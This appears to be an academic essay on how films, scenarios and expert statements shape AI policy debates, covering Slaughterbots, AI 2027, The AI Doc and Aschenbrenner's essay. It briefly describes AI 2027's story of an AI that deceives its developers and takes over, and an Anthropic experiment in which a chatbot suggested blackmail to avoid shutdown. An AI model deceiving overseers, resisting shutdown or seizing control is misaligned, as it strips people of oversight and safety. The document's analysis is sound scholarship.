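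Paul Scharre, a defence analyst who had worked on the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, called the film "very much science fiction" in an article excerpted by CNAS (2017), the think tank where Scharre works. Scharre accepted that the technology was feasible but rejected four other premises, quoted in Mind Matters (2018): that governments would mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no defence would work against them, that governments could not keep military-grade weapons from terrorists, and that terrorists could carry out large coordinated attacks. Scharre also pointed out that terrorists could already get the basic technology, which made it doubtful that a treaty would keep it from them.

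Russell and three colleagues from the Future of Life Institute answered point by point in *Why You Should Fear "Slaughterbots"* (2018). They argued mainly that a weapon that needs no human operator lets a small group kill as many people as it can afford drones for. They added that terrorists might build a few drones themselves but could obtain thousands only if arms companies were mass-producing them, and that a treaty could prevent mass production.

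In a final response, excerpted by CNAS (2018), Scharre wrote that people who agreed about the technology could still disagree about how governments and societies would react to it. That seems a fair account of the dispute. Governments have since mass-produced cheap, lethal drones for the war in Ukraine, which supports part of Russell's case. But people steer most of those drones, armies use them mainly against soldiers, and, as Scharre expected, both sides have put great effort into defences.

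*Slaughterbots* called for a ban on autonomous weapons, but no treaty banning them was in force in late 2026. The UN secretary-general had called for a binding treaty by that year, and the UN expert group had until 2026 to work out the elements of a possible agreement. The Geneva talks work by consensus, so Russia or any other military power can block a ban. The film gave campaigners a vivid example, but nobody has shown that it changed a government's position.

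### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a detailed story about the next few years of AI development. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who had criticised the company's approach to safety, wrote it with the blogger Scott Alexander and three other researchers, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. They worked through one period at a time, asking what would plausibly happen next, then discarded the first version and began again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. Supplements set out their forecasts for computing power, the pace of AI progress and other matters, so readers could challenge the assumptions in a way that Dark Winter's players could not.

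In the story, an American company called OpenBrain automates programming and then AI research, while China steals one of its models and tries to catch up. In late 2027 OpenBrain's researchers find evidence that their newest system is deceiving them. A committee of company and government officials has to decide whether to keep using it, and the story then splits into two endings.

In the "race" ending, the committee continues because China is only months behind. The AI gains the government's trust, takes control of the economy and the military, and kills almost everyone with biological weapons in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts the system, brings in outside researchers and replaces it with models whose reasoning people can follow. The United States still builds a superintelligent AI first and reaches a settlement with China, but a very small group ends up with enormous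 power.

The authors wrote the second ending to show a more hopeful outcome, and stressed that it was not a recommendation. They said they aimed to predict accurately. They were closer to Knaggård's problem brokers than to Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs, since they described a danger without proposing a bill or treaty.

In May 2025, weeks after the scenario was published, Vice President JD Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that he had read it. Douthat asked whether the government could pause AI development if the technology seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because if China did not pause too, Americans could find themselves at the mercy of Chinese AI.

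Vance's answer is good evidence that he read the story, but it does little to show that it changed his mind. *AI 2027* presents the race with China as one reason AI became so dangerous to humanity, whereas Vance treated the race as a reason not to stop developing AI. Two months later the administration published an AI Action Plan whose title began "Winning the Race". Nobody has publicly traced a US law, budget or executive order to *AI 2027*. Members of Congress who share its concerns could have got them from many other sources, including *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay series by Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI employee.

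Kokotajlo and his co-authors have revised the forecasts in *AI 2027* more than once. When they published the scenario, Kokotajlo already thought 2028 was a better central estimate than 2027. At the end of 2025 the group released a new model that put the full automation of programming about three years later than its earlier model had. In spring 2026, after rapid progress in AI coding, they moved their estimates earlier. Such changes are normal in forecasting, but the date in the title let critics treat any delay as a failure of the whole argument.

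### The AI Doc

*The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* opened in US cinemas on 27 March 2026. Daniel Roher and Charlie Tyrell directed it, and the team included makers of two Oscar-winning films, *Navalny* and *Everything Everywhere All at Once*. They interviewed more than 40 people, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to *A group of Oscar winners set out to make the definitive AI* (2026), an Associated Press story in the Lethbridge Herald. The directors present predictions of medical breakthroughs and predictions of mass unemployment and catastrophe, without siding with either. Roher uses "apocaloptimist" to mean someone who expects both great harm and great benefit, and thinks people can still influence the balance between them.

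Tristan Harris, who had warned Biden's aide Bruce Reed about AI in 2023, appears in the documentary and hoped it would do for AI what *An Inconvenient Truth* had done for climate change. He urged people to watch it with friends, colleagues or their church group. He aimed to build a mass movement, in which a shared understanding of the danger would come before any particular law.

Viewers with different politics drew different lessons from the film. Siskind and Gormely (2026), of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a national security think tank, recommended it to congressional staff in *The One Movie You Have to See to Understand the Promise*. They praised it for covering both sides without oversimplifying, and it led them to ask, among other things, whether the most powerful models could be kept in American hands. Harris drew nearly the opposite lesson in Democracy Now!'s *The AI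 Doc* (2026), arguing that the race will change only when people fear a loss for everyone more than they fear losing to a rival. Supporters of deterrence and supporters of a nuclear freeze likewise both used *The Day After* to defend their positions.

The trailer had 5.8 million views on YouTube by the spring, although many of those viewers may never have watched the documentary itself. The documentary has given campaigners something to show and discuss, but there is no evidence so far that it has changed a vote or a policy.

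### Paying for attention

*The AI Doc* came out during a larger effort to warn the public about human extinction from AI. For about a decade, wealthy technology donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars persuading universities, think tanks, AI companies and governments to take the risk seriously. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes how some of the groups involved then turned to the general public. One of them, the Seismic Foundation, had found that people ranked existential risk last among possible concerns about AI, below job losses and damage to relationships.

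The viewing figures of ControlAI, a British non-profit, show why these groups pay established creators. The videos on its own YouTube channel in 2025 and early 2026 got just over 8,000 views in total. One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator got 1.6 million, and a sponsored episode of the science programme *SciShow* got 1.8 million. The Future of Life Institute, which had made *Slaughterbots*, funded 30 media projects in about a year and planned to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship in Berkeley supported about a dozen creators for eight weeks, on condition that 60% of their output in that time concerned AI's effects on society, which could include effects on jobs as well as catastrophe.

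Paying for a video does not guarantee that its maker agrees with the message. Hank Green, who made the sponsored *SciShow* episode, told the newspaper that he took the warnings seriously but leaned towards thinking it "silly" that AI would kill everyone. Competition for viewers can also distort the evidence. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid being shut down. Few people watched until he replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", a detail from deeper in the company's paper. The video then reached 10 million views. Like the smallpox slide in Dark Winter, the new title had a basis in its source but drew attention to the most extreme part.

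The campaign also has well-funded opponents. Political committees backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures allied with President Trump call its members "doomers" and accuse them of holding back American progress. David Sacks, the former White House official responsible for AI, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's negative view of AI. Views and subscriber numbers cannot show which side is persuading legislators.

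Real AI systems may worry legislators more than any of these productions do. On 16 April 2026, three weeks after *The AI Doc* opened, members of a House subcommittee held a roundtable on AI. Representative Eli Crane, an Arizona Republican, asked the experts whether the AI race might mean "simultaneously engineering our own destruction". *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Dave Min's office, reports that many members were alarmed by what companies had disclosed, especially Anthropic's decision to limit access to its Mythos model because it appeared able to hack banks and government agencies. The account mentions neither the documentary nor *AI 2027*. Either could have made Crane's question easier to ask in public, but the Mythos announcement is enough to explain its timing.

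## What fiction does to beliefs about AI, and how politicians use its images

Most stories about AI draw on a few old images. In one, a creature turns on its maker, as in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818). In another, machines built as servants seize control, as in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", and in the *Terminator* films, which began in 1984.

Critics say these images distort public debate about AI. Experiments give this claim only limited support, since a frightening picture or phrase by itself hardly changes what most people think. Politicians still use the images to make a danger vivid or to make a warning sound foolish.

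### Machines with human bodies

Stephen Cave, Kanta Dihal and colleagues made the best-known case against the stock images. Their project, run by Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence and the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, held four workshops with more than 150 experts in 2017 and 2018. The findings are in the Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*.

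Critics' main complaint is that fiction usually gives AI a human body. It does so because people think of themselves as the model of intelligence and imagine machines doing human jobs, and because films need actors. Exceptions such as E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops*, in which humanity depends on a system that spans the world, are less familiar than the Terminator.

Stories about AI also tend towards extremes, because a world in which nothing goes wrong makes a dull plot and studios prefer to finance films that resemble earlier successes. News organisations then reuse images from these films. Emilia Javorsky of the Future of Life Institute, the non-profit behind *Slaughterbots*, recalls in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that every early article about the group's work on AI risk "had a Terminator in it". Japanese fiction, by contrast, more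 often portrays an intelligent machine as a friend or a tool. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) gives the example of Doraemon, a pudgy robot cat.

According to Cave and colleagues, misleading stories can affect policy because policymakers may believe them or respond to voters who do. Either way, policymakers could regulate a danger that does not exist and neglect problems that are harder to dramatise, such as biased decisions by software or the loss of privacy. Discussion of work also suffers if people picture robots taking whole jobs and overlook how AI changes particular tasks.

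The argument is plausible, but it came from expert discussion, and the Royal Society report does not identify a law that a film distorted. Some workshop participants thought that extreme fears about nuclear power had done some good by encouraging engineers to take safety seriously from the start.

Part of the argument is also out of date. In 2018 the report said that human-like AI might take decades or centuries, if it was possible at all, and so treated much of the fiction as a distraction. AI has since advanced far faster than that. The criticism of humanoid robots holds up better, because the systems that most worry governments are software without bodies. An analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles found that films about AI also kept returning to control and its loss. That theme is harder to dismiss, because many AI researchers have the same worry.

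### Do "killer robots" frighten people?

Campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons call them "killer robots", and news articles about the proposed ban often carry pictures from the *Terminator* films. Supporters of the weapons accuse the campaigners of using popular culture to scare the public, and both sides assume that these images affect what people think of the weapons.

The political scientists Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter tested this assumption in a 2018 study, which they summarised for the political science website Good Authority. They asked a representative sample of 1,000 Americans which popular science fiction films and series they had seen, and what they thought of autonomous weapons. Half answered the film questions first, so that the films would be fresh in their minds. They also tested whether calling the weapons "killer robots" made people more hostile to them.

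Neither the label nor the order of the questions made a significant difference across the whole sample. People who had seen a lot of science fiction were more opposed to the weapons, and their opposition was stronger if they had answered the film questions first. But this was true only of the most devoted viewers. When explaining their views in their own words, few people mentioned science fiction. Most gave moral, philosophical or tactical reasons for not wanting machines to decide whom to kill.

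The link between watching science fiction and opposing the weapons does not show that the films caused the opposition, because people who already distrust machines may choose films in which machines go wrong. The effect of question order is better evidence of causation because the order was assigned at random, but it appeared only in a small part of the sample.

The lack of an overall effect is also limited evidence. Most Americans had known about the Terminator for decades, so one more reminder might add little even if the films had originally influenced them. Young and Carpenter do show that campaigners' choice of words is unlikely to explain the widespread dislike of these weapons. How far fiction affects the campaigners and diplomats themselves is a separate question. Carpenter points out in *Rethinking the Political Science Fiction Nexus* that scholars often assert a connection between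 popular culture and global policy but rarely examine it with observational data.

### Dystopian stories and political violence

In *It's the End of the World and They Know It*, Jones and Paris (2018) found clearer effects, but on attitudes to political violence. They ran three experiments with 272 adults and about 700 students. In each, some participants read a passage from *The Hunger Games*, a series about a rebellion against a cruel elite, and watched scenes from the film. A control group did neither. Everyone then rated how far various actions were justified against an unjust government, from 0 ("never justifiable") to 100 ("always justifiable").

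Across the three experiments, the average rating for armed rebellion was 27 in the *Hunger Games* group and 20 in the control group. For violent protest, the averages were 27 and 21. Trust in politicians and views on peaceful civil disobedience hardly differed between the groups.

The researchers also checked whether violent scenes alone could explain the result. In the second experiment, some students watched clips from the *Fast and Furious* films, which are violent but not about oppressive governments, and showed no significant increase. In the third, some read and watched news about the Thai anti-government protests of 2013 and 2014, including footage of tear gas and bloody injuries. Jones and Paris write in Good Authority that the real events had little effect on attitudes, while the fictional rebellion had more. However, the *Hunger Games* group in that experiment differed significantly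 on violent protest only from the news group. It scored about five points higher than the control group, a difference that could have been due to chance.

These results show a shift in the average position on a scale, not that 7% more people came to support rebellion. Even after the film, the average was much closer to "never" than to "always". Still, a plot can apparently make a drastic action seem somewhat more justified for a while. A film in which the heroes save the world by destroying an AI might similarly make extraordinary measures against AI more acceptable, but Jones and Paris did not test that.

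### Pictures need words

A larger experiment, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021), dealt with AI directly. The researchers surveyed 1,936 American adults in March 2020. Everyone read a short definition of AI. Some then read that AI could improve lives and solve many problems, some that it "could spell the end of humanity", some both and some neither. The researchers also showed people one of three sets of pictures, or none. The sets showed virtual assistants such as Siri, friendly household robots, or three villains (a Terminator, Skynet and Ultron).

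Participants then said whether they supported developing AI, funding research on it or banning it. Their combined answers gave a score from 0 to 4, in which 2 was neutral and higher scores meant more support for AI. People who had read the hopeful sentence averaged 2.59, and those who had read the frightening one averaged 2.41. The difference is about a sixth of a standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. Neither average differed significantly from the 2.50 among people who had read no such sentence.

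The pictures had no significant effect by themselves and only a small one in combination with the text. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw the film villains and read the sentence about the end of humanity, and highest, at 2.70, among those who saw Siri and read the hopeful sentence. Even the least supportive group was slightly on the favourable side of neutral. Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people needed the text to know what to conclude about AI from the pictures. This fits Balzacq's view of securitization, in which an image helps a speaker persuade an audience but does not replace the speaker's argument.

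### Vivid disasters and vague improvements

Fiction may influence what people can imagine more than what they expect. For *Envisioning AI futures*, Vicsek and Pinter (2026) interviewed 60 students in Budapest, half before ChatGPT appeared and half in 2024 and 2025. None studied science or technology. The interviewers asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, and separately asked what they thought would really happen.

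The students described bad futures easily, often by drawing on films. One described people fleeing through flames in a war against robots, and another answered, "Like the Matrix!" About a third used a film title as shorthand like this. Their good futures were much vaguer. One student said that health care and education would be "much better" and every country more secure, without explaining how. Only 15 of the 60 students said they liked science fiction, so its images had reached many who did not seek them out.

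The students did not usually treat the films as predictions, but many thought milder versions of the same problems could occur. Vicsek and Pinter worry that people who can picture only disasters will find it hard to discuss what they want from AI. The interviews cannot show how much of this comes from films, because no comparison group had grown up without them. Disasters may simply be easier to describe than gradual improvements.

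A story about a person's own life may be more persuasive than a film about strangers. *The As-If Machine* (2026) describes an AI system that helps people write about how their lives might go under a different government policy. One experiment, on science funding, had 1,007 participants, and another, on the cybersecurity of satellites, had 894. For comparison, some participants read an expert's story on the same topic, and others used the system to write about something unrelated.

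On science funding, writing a personal story changed policy attitudes by 0.16 standard deviations more than reading the expert's story, and not significantly more than writing about something unrelated. On satellites, it changed attitudes by 0.54 standard deviations more than reading the expert's story and 0.67 more than writing about something unrelated. Both differences are several times the gap between the hopeful and frightening sentences about AI. This may be because few people had firm opinions about satellite security beforehand. If so, writing personal stories might also change attitudes toward unfamiliar dangers from AI, though views on AI have probably become firmer as more people have used it.

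Science fiction might also help speakers who present AI as a threat to all humanity. Three studies in China, described in PsyPost's *Science fiction may help foster a sense of global solidarity*, found that exposure to science fiction made people identify more with humanity as a whole. Macrosecuritization needs an audience that cares about the survival of the species, and science fiction may slightly enlarge that audience. Those people would not necessarily accept a particular treaty or ban.

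### What an experiment can miss

None of these experiments showed people a whole film about AI and then asked whether they wanted governments to regulate it. Most used a few pages, a clip or a single sentence. A two-hour film that viewers chose themselves and discussed with friends could have a larger effect, and decades of such films could have an even larger one.

The researchers also usually measured attitudes immediately after the exposure. An effect that fades within a day would hardly matter for a law that takes a year to pass. The surveys on *The Day After* are a better guide because they involved a whole film and some took place months later. They found little lasting effect.

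Studies of people's ordinary viewing cover a longer period, but the people in them chose what to watch. In Jones and Paris's experiments, people who already knew *The Hunger Games* accepted violent action more readily than those who did not, by about 8 points on the scale, or 6 after adjustment for age and sex. The series might have changed their views permanently, or it might have appealed to people who were already rebellious. *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, a Hungarian review of English-language research published up to 2025, concludes that the genre's influence is complex and depends heavily on context.

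### Emails to 7,300 legislators

Legislators might respond to stories differently from other people, since advocates compete for their attention every day. In late 2021 the political scientists Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff ran an experiment on every US state legislature, reported in *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*. They worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 legislative offices about AI policy and invite them to a webinar that December.

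Chance determined which of six emails each office received. The emails used one of three approaches:

- a narrative, such as the growing competition between the United States and China, or the wrongful arrest of Robert Williams after an error by facial recognition software;
- expert information, with facts about AI and a fact sheet;
- basic background on the think tank, with a link to its website, which served as the control.

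Each approach had two versions, one emphasising economic and technological competition and the other ethics. The researchers then recorded whether anyone in the office clicked a link for more information, registered for the webinar or attended it.

Schiff and Schiff found that engagement was 34% higher with the narrative than with the control, and 28% higher with expert information than with the control. The difference between the two was too small to show that stories worked better than facts. Offices were as interested in the ethical version as in the economic one, regardless of party. Engagement was higher in legislatures with more staff and longer sessions, and among legislators in states that had not yet passed any law on AI.

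These are relative increases, so their practical size depends on how many offices responded to the control email. If 30 in every thousand had responded, for example, a 34% increase would mean about 40 in every thousand. A click takes only a second and may have come from an aide. It shows that someone thought the subject deserved a look, which is a step towards the policy agenda, but it doesn't show that the legislator agreed with the email or would vote for anything. Attending a webinar is better evidence of interest because it takes more time.

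The control email also contained less information about AI, so some of the increase may have come from giving offices any substantial information, whether or not it was a story. The experiment shows that an advocate with a true story can compete with an expert for a legislator's attention. Because the stories concerned real events and rivalries, it does not show that fiction can do the same. An email about a machine uprising might have done worse, especially in 2021, when few legislators had used a chatbot.

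### Does the public lead Congress?

A film could also reach legislators indirectly, if it got the public talking about AI and politicians then took up the subject. In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (2024), Daniel Schiff examined whether politicians take up subjects the public is discussing. He collected 4.9 million public messages on Twitter that used the hashtag #AI between 2017 and 2019, along with 1,477 messages about AI from members of Congress and 5,773 *New York Times* articles. He sorted them by whether they discussed innovation and the economy, ethics, or international competition, then tested whether there was more discussion in Congress in weeks with more public discussion.

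The table gives the estimated change in Congress's messages in a week when public messages on the same subject rose by one standard deviation.

| Subject | Congress's average messages per week | Estimated extra messages | Increase | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in general | 6.66 | 1.49 | 22.4% | Yes |
| Innovation and the economy | 2.28 | 0.46 | 20.2% | Yes |
| Ethics | 1.98 | 0.26 | 13.1% | No |
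| International competition | 0.81 | 0.03 | 3.7% | No |

In the other direction, a similar rise in Congress's messages went with only a 2.4% increase in the public's. A second method, based on whether changes in one group came before changes in the other, gave similar results. This suggests that the public led Congress more than the reverse.

The estimate of 13.1% for ethics could be due to chance, or it could reflect a real effect that was too small to detect with so few messages. During these years, ethics rose from almost none of Congress's messages about AI to about half, while its share of the public's messages rose only from 5–6% to 8%. Members of Congress must have got most of their interest in ethics from sources other than the public, perhaps from researchers and advocacy groups.

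Schiff warns against treating the results as proof of cause and effect. The models leave out accidents, scandals and other events that could have prompted both groups to speak. People who use the hashtag #AI are probably more enthusiastic about the technology than the average voter. Even the largest effect was only one or two extra messages a week from all of Congress, and posting on social media is only a symbolic act. The data also predate ChatGPT and have no separate category for human extinction.

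Together with the email experiment, the study suggests that concern about AI ethics reaches legislators more easily through an organisation that contacts them than through public discussion. A film-maker who wants to influence a law may therefore do better to help such an organisation than to rely on viewers talking about the film.

### Frankenstein in Congress

Politicians can save time by referring to a famous story, because few voters know how an AI system could escape its developers' control but nearly everyone knows roughly what happens in *Frankenstein*. *'Dr. Frankenstein is telling us the monster is escaping'* (Hale, 2026) reported on US lawmakers who wanted guardrails on AI before the midterm elections, at a time when company leaders' own warnings were at the centre of debate.

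The choice of story also affects the remedy. The Frankenstein comparison presents AI developers as both the best witnesses to the danger and the people responsible for it, which supports laws that supervise them or hold them liable for harm. The Terminator comparison presents the machine as an enemy, which fits more easily with calls to defeat or ban it.

Politicians also mention science fiction to persuade audiences that technology they once considered impossible is now real. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, did this on 16 May 2023 when he opened a Senate hearing at which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified. He said AI systems were "no longer fantasies of science fiction", then listed harms that were already happening, including disinformation, housing discrimination and voice cloning.

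### "Science fiction" as a dismissal

The same phrase can make a warning sound childish. In 2016, just before the Academy Awards, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, told policymakers not to take their cues from "techno-pocalypse" films. ITIF (2016) jokingly proposed an Oscar for the best of them and suggested celebrating them "rather than let them arouse our fears". Paul Scharre's description of *Slaughterbots* as "very much science fiction" was similarly dismissive, but Scharre also gave specific reasons for doubting its plot.

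Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a master's degree in AI, told the *New York Times* in March 2023 that he spent a surprising amount of time explaining to his colleagues that the chief dangers of AI would not come from "evil robots with red lasers coming out of their eyes".

Dismissals like these can contribute to desecuritization, because extraordinary measures lose their justification if a speaker persuades the audience that a threat to survival is fictional. An issue can only be desecuritized if the audience has already accepted it as a threat, though. If the audience hasn't, the dismissal prevents a securitizing move from succeeding.

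When a speaker dismisses a fictional fear about AI, the effect on policy depends on whether they point to other dangers. Obernolte's remark implied that AI had other, more important dangers, so the subject could stay on the policy agenda as a matter for ordinary regulation. A speaker who attributes every fear about AI to Hollywood gives legislators a reason to drop the subject.

A politician can also move a discussion away from survival without mocking anyone. At the May 2023 hearing, Blumenthal read out Altman's earlier statement that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He suggested that Altman might have been thinking of the effect on jobs, which he called "my biggest nightmare", and Altman answered the question about jobs. Unemployment is a serious problem, but Congress has ordinary ways to deal with it, such as training and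 benefits. Another witness, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman had not said what his worst fear was. Altman replied that it was causing "significant harm to the world", which was much vaguer than the statement Blumenthal had read.

Calling a warning science fiction is a reasonable objection when the warning depends on something that only happens in films, such as a machine that hates people, but many warnings about AI do not. Javorsky says that real AI systems have "no malevolence" but still considers them dangerous, because a system can cause great harm while pursuing a goal that its developers specified badly. Young and Carpenter's results are also evidence against the idea that people fear autonomous weapons mainly because of films.

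Resemblance to a film is not evidence for or against a danger. When Reagan asked about *WarGames*, General Vessey had his staff look into the scenario rather than dismissing it as only a film.

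## How official and expert texts present AI as a threat to a nation or to humanity

Officials who write government strategies and scientists who write open letters rarely mention Frankenstein or the Terminator, but like fiction writers, they have to decide whom AI endangers, where the danger comes from and how urgently to respond. In the United States, national security bodies have tended to write about falling behind a rival country, while researchers have tended to write about a danger to everyone. Before 2021, neither danger was the main subject of federal AI policy.

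### Innovation first, 2016 to 2020

Daniel Schiff's Twitter study covered public posts by members of Congress. In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (2023), Schiff studied the executive branch by coding 63 documents from 2016 to 2020 that the government had listed as central to its AI strategy.

Schiff counted both gradual and sudden developments as focusing events. Almost 96% of those in these documents concerned matters such as technical advances, military rivalry and industry's adoption of AI. The rest were scandals, disasters and protests. Federal officials seldom mentioned wrongful arrests or biased hiring software, though the press had reported widely on both. They also hardly mentioned the warnings about AI from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, despite the two men's fame.

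Ethics appeared in 57 of the documents and innovation in 59, but innovation was the most frequent theme in 40, ethics in 12 and geopolitics in only four. Officials often raised ethics in an introduction but said little about it in their recommendations. Many wanted the public to trust AI mainly so that people would use it. The problem they mentioned most often was that the country might fail to realise AI's benefits.

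Schiff uses Kingdon's framework to suggest why ethical statements so rarely became policies. A proposal survives in the policy stream if officials consider it technically feasible and compatible with their values. Engineers could offer partial fixes for privacy, but nobody had a technical fix for inequality, and redistributing wealth went beyond what most agencies would consider. Agencies also kept to their usual work. The road safety agency could deal with crashes involving self-driving cars, but not with the technology's wider effects on society.

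Schiff coded the documents alone and left out congressional hearings, so another researcher might get different counts. But a few disputed paragraphs could not explain the gap between 40 documents and four.

### The 2023 extinction statement, clause by clause

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a one-sentence warning. According to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the signatories included the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had both won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The head of Anthropic and AI scientists in China also signed.

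The sentence begins with "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI". "Extinction" makes this a claim about survival, and the referent object must be humanity, although the sentence does not name it. The sentence attributes the danger to the technology, not to a country that might misuse it or a company that might build it carelessly. Yet "mitigating" and "risk" are terms from risk management.

The signatories say that this "should be a global priority". They want every government to put it ahead of most other issues, but they do not say what any government should do. People who wanted a treaty, a licensing system or only more research could all sign.

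The sentence ends by placing AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". These comparisons are the closest it comes to suggesting a remedy, and they suggest different ones. Governments prepare for pandemics mostly with disease surveillance, vaccines and public health services. They have tried to prevent nuclear war with deterrence, secrecy, inspections and treaties. A reader can therefore take the statement as support for routine precautions or for much more drastic measures.

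The statement on AI extinction is an incomplete securitizing move, because it presents a threat to survival without calling for any particular measure. The organisers seem to have wanted attention first. In a preamble quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), they wrote that people could find it difficult to voice concerns about AI's most severe risks and that they hoped to "open up discussion". In their announcement, *Statement on AI Extinction*, they said they hoped to move the subject further into the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable. The vagueness helped, because a specific demand would probably have put off some signatories, especially company heads whose businesses it might have restricted.

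### What leaders did with the sentence

Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the whole one-sentence statement to the European Parliament on 13 September 2023. She accepted its warning, but the measures she proposed were ordinary regulation and some help for the industry: minimum global standards for AI, an international panel of experts similar to the one on climate change, and access to Europe's supercomputers for AI start-ups. The Commission had proposed its AI Act in April 2021, two years before the statement.

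The British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted the same sentence in a speech on 26 October 2023, a week before hosting the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. He also told people not to lose sleep over the risk. In the Bletchley Declaration, the United States, China, the European Union and more than 20 other countries acknowledged that AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They did not mention extinction, and they committed mainly to research and further talks.

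Both leaders clearly knew of the statement, and it gave them a quotation signed by prominent people. It is harder to show that it changed their plans. On 24 May 2023, six days before it was published, Sunak discussed existential threats with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and those conversations could explain his interest just as well. The statement clearly reached the symbolic agenda of speeches and declarations, but neither leader used it to justify an extraordinary measure.

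### "The United States must win"

Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, is book-length and far more explicit about what governments should do. He had recently lost his job at OpenAI, where he worked on the safety of superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than any human. Aschenbrenner (2024) predicted that the US government would be running some form of project to build superintelligence by 2027 or 2028.

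His central claim, in the chapter *The Free World Must Prevail*, is that "superintelligence is a matter of national security, and the United States must win". Calling superintelligence a matter of national security moves it out of business and science and into the field where governments most readily accept secrecy and exceptional powers. The referent object is the United States, and elsewhere in the chapter it is the "free world", whose "very survival" he says is at stake. "Must win" turns the danger into a contest with the Chinese Communist Party. He supports the claim with a comparison to the Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition with a 20- or 30-year lead in military technology destroyed the Iraqi army in 100 hours of ground combat. He argues that a lead of a year or two in superintelligence could be equally decisive, even against a country with nuclear weapons.

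Aschenbrenner then says that AI companies must "rapidly and radically" secure their laboratories against Chinese spies, build their computing centres in the United States and work with the military and intelligence agencies. His argument has all the parts of a securitizing move, including a sign that he knows he is asking for something abnormal. Dubach's May 2026 review, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, quotes him admitting that he "would almost never advocate for heavy government involvement in technology or industry".

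Aschenbrenner also fears for humanity. In a sympathetic post about the essay, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson observes that Aschenbrenner worries both about AI serving authoritarian governments and about AI acting against everyone, but much more about the first. In the chapter on China, Aschenbrenner refers several times to "self-destruction", by which he mostly means new weapons that could kill enormous numbers of people. In his plan, however, protecting humanity depends on the United States winning first.

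### Does the essay encourage a race?

Six weeks later, the forum essay *Against Aschenbrenner* (Deogin, 2024) offered the most detailed criticism based on securitization theory, arguing that *Situational Awareness* helps to create the race it claims to describe. Deogin counted 31 uses of "national security" and six of "humanity". Of seven uses of "existential", only one clearly referred to the danger AI itself poses to humanity, while three referred to an "existential race" with China. These counts are crude, since a writer can discuss the end of the world without using "humanity" or "existential", but they match the order of Aschenbrenner's priorities.

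Deogin's argument relies on a 2023 thesis by Nathan Sears, who examined attempts to present nuclear weapons, climate change and other dangers as threats to all humanity. These attempts tended to fail when the great powers put national survival first. Once officials believe that losing a race would be fatal, they may keep racing even without a close rival. The United States continued to build the atomic bomb after the German bomb project had failed, and in the late 1950s many Americans believed in a nonexistent "missile gap" with the Soviet Union. Deogin also complains that Aschenbrenner dismisses a pause in AI development in a few words, although his whole strategy depends on a pause being impossible.

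Aschenbrenner had already given the best reply in his essay, where he argues that a lead makes caution possible. A country two years ahead could stop for six months at a dangerous moment or devote much of its computing power to safety research, but a country two months ahead would not dare. He considers a treaty unrealistic at first because the gains from cheating would be too great. In the 1980s, the United States and the Soviet Union could safely give up some nuclear weapons because each still had thousands, so a secret programme to build a few more would have changed little. If a few months' lead in AI were decisive, one secret programme could determine the outcome. He would therefore wait until an American victory was certain, then offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs in return for limits on dangerous uses.

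The point about cheating is strong, and Deogin needs more support for the hope that each side could watch the other closely enough to prevent it. But Aschenbrenner's own plan is weakened by his assumption that a short lead would let the United States disable China's nuclear weapons. If so, China would have a powerful reason to attack before that happened, and Aschenbrenner concedes that the incentives for first strikes would be "tremendous". His plan also requires a government that has treated its lead as a matter of survival to give up part of that lead for safety. He doesn't show that it would, and Deogin's two historical examples suggest that it might not.

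Some critics questioned the forecast instead. Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, argued that the prediction of human-level AI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. The speed of AI progress since then has weakened that objection but has not settled the separate question of whether a race is the right response.

### Threat language and risk language in US texts

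Two famous texts cannot show how Americans in authority usually write about AI. In *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025) examined 25 texts from government bodies, scientific and technical organisations, and the press. They labelled the ideas in these texts with 30 codes, some taken from securitization theory and others added after a first round of analysis.

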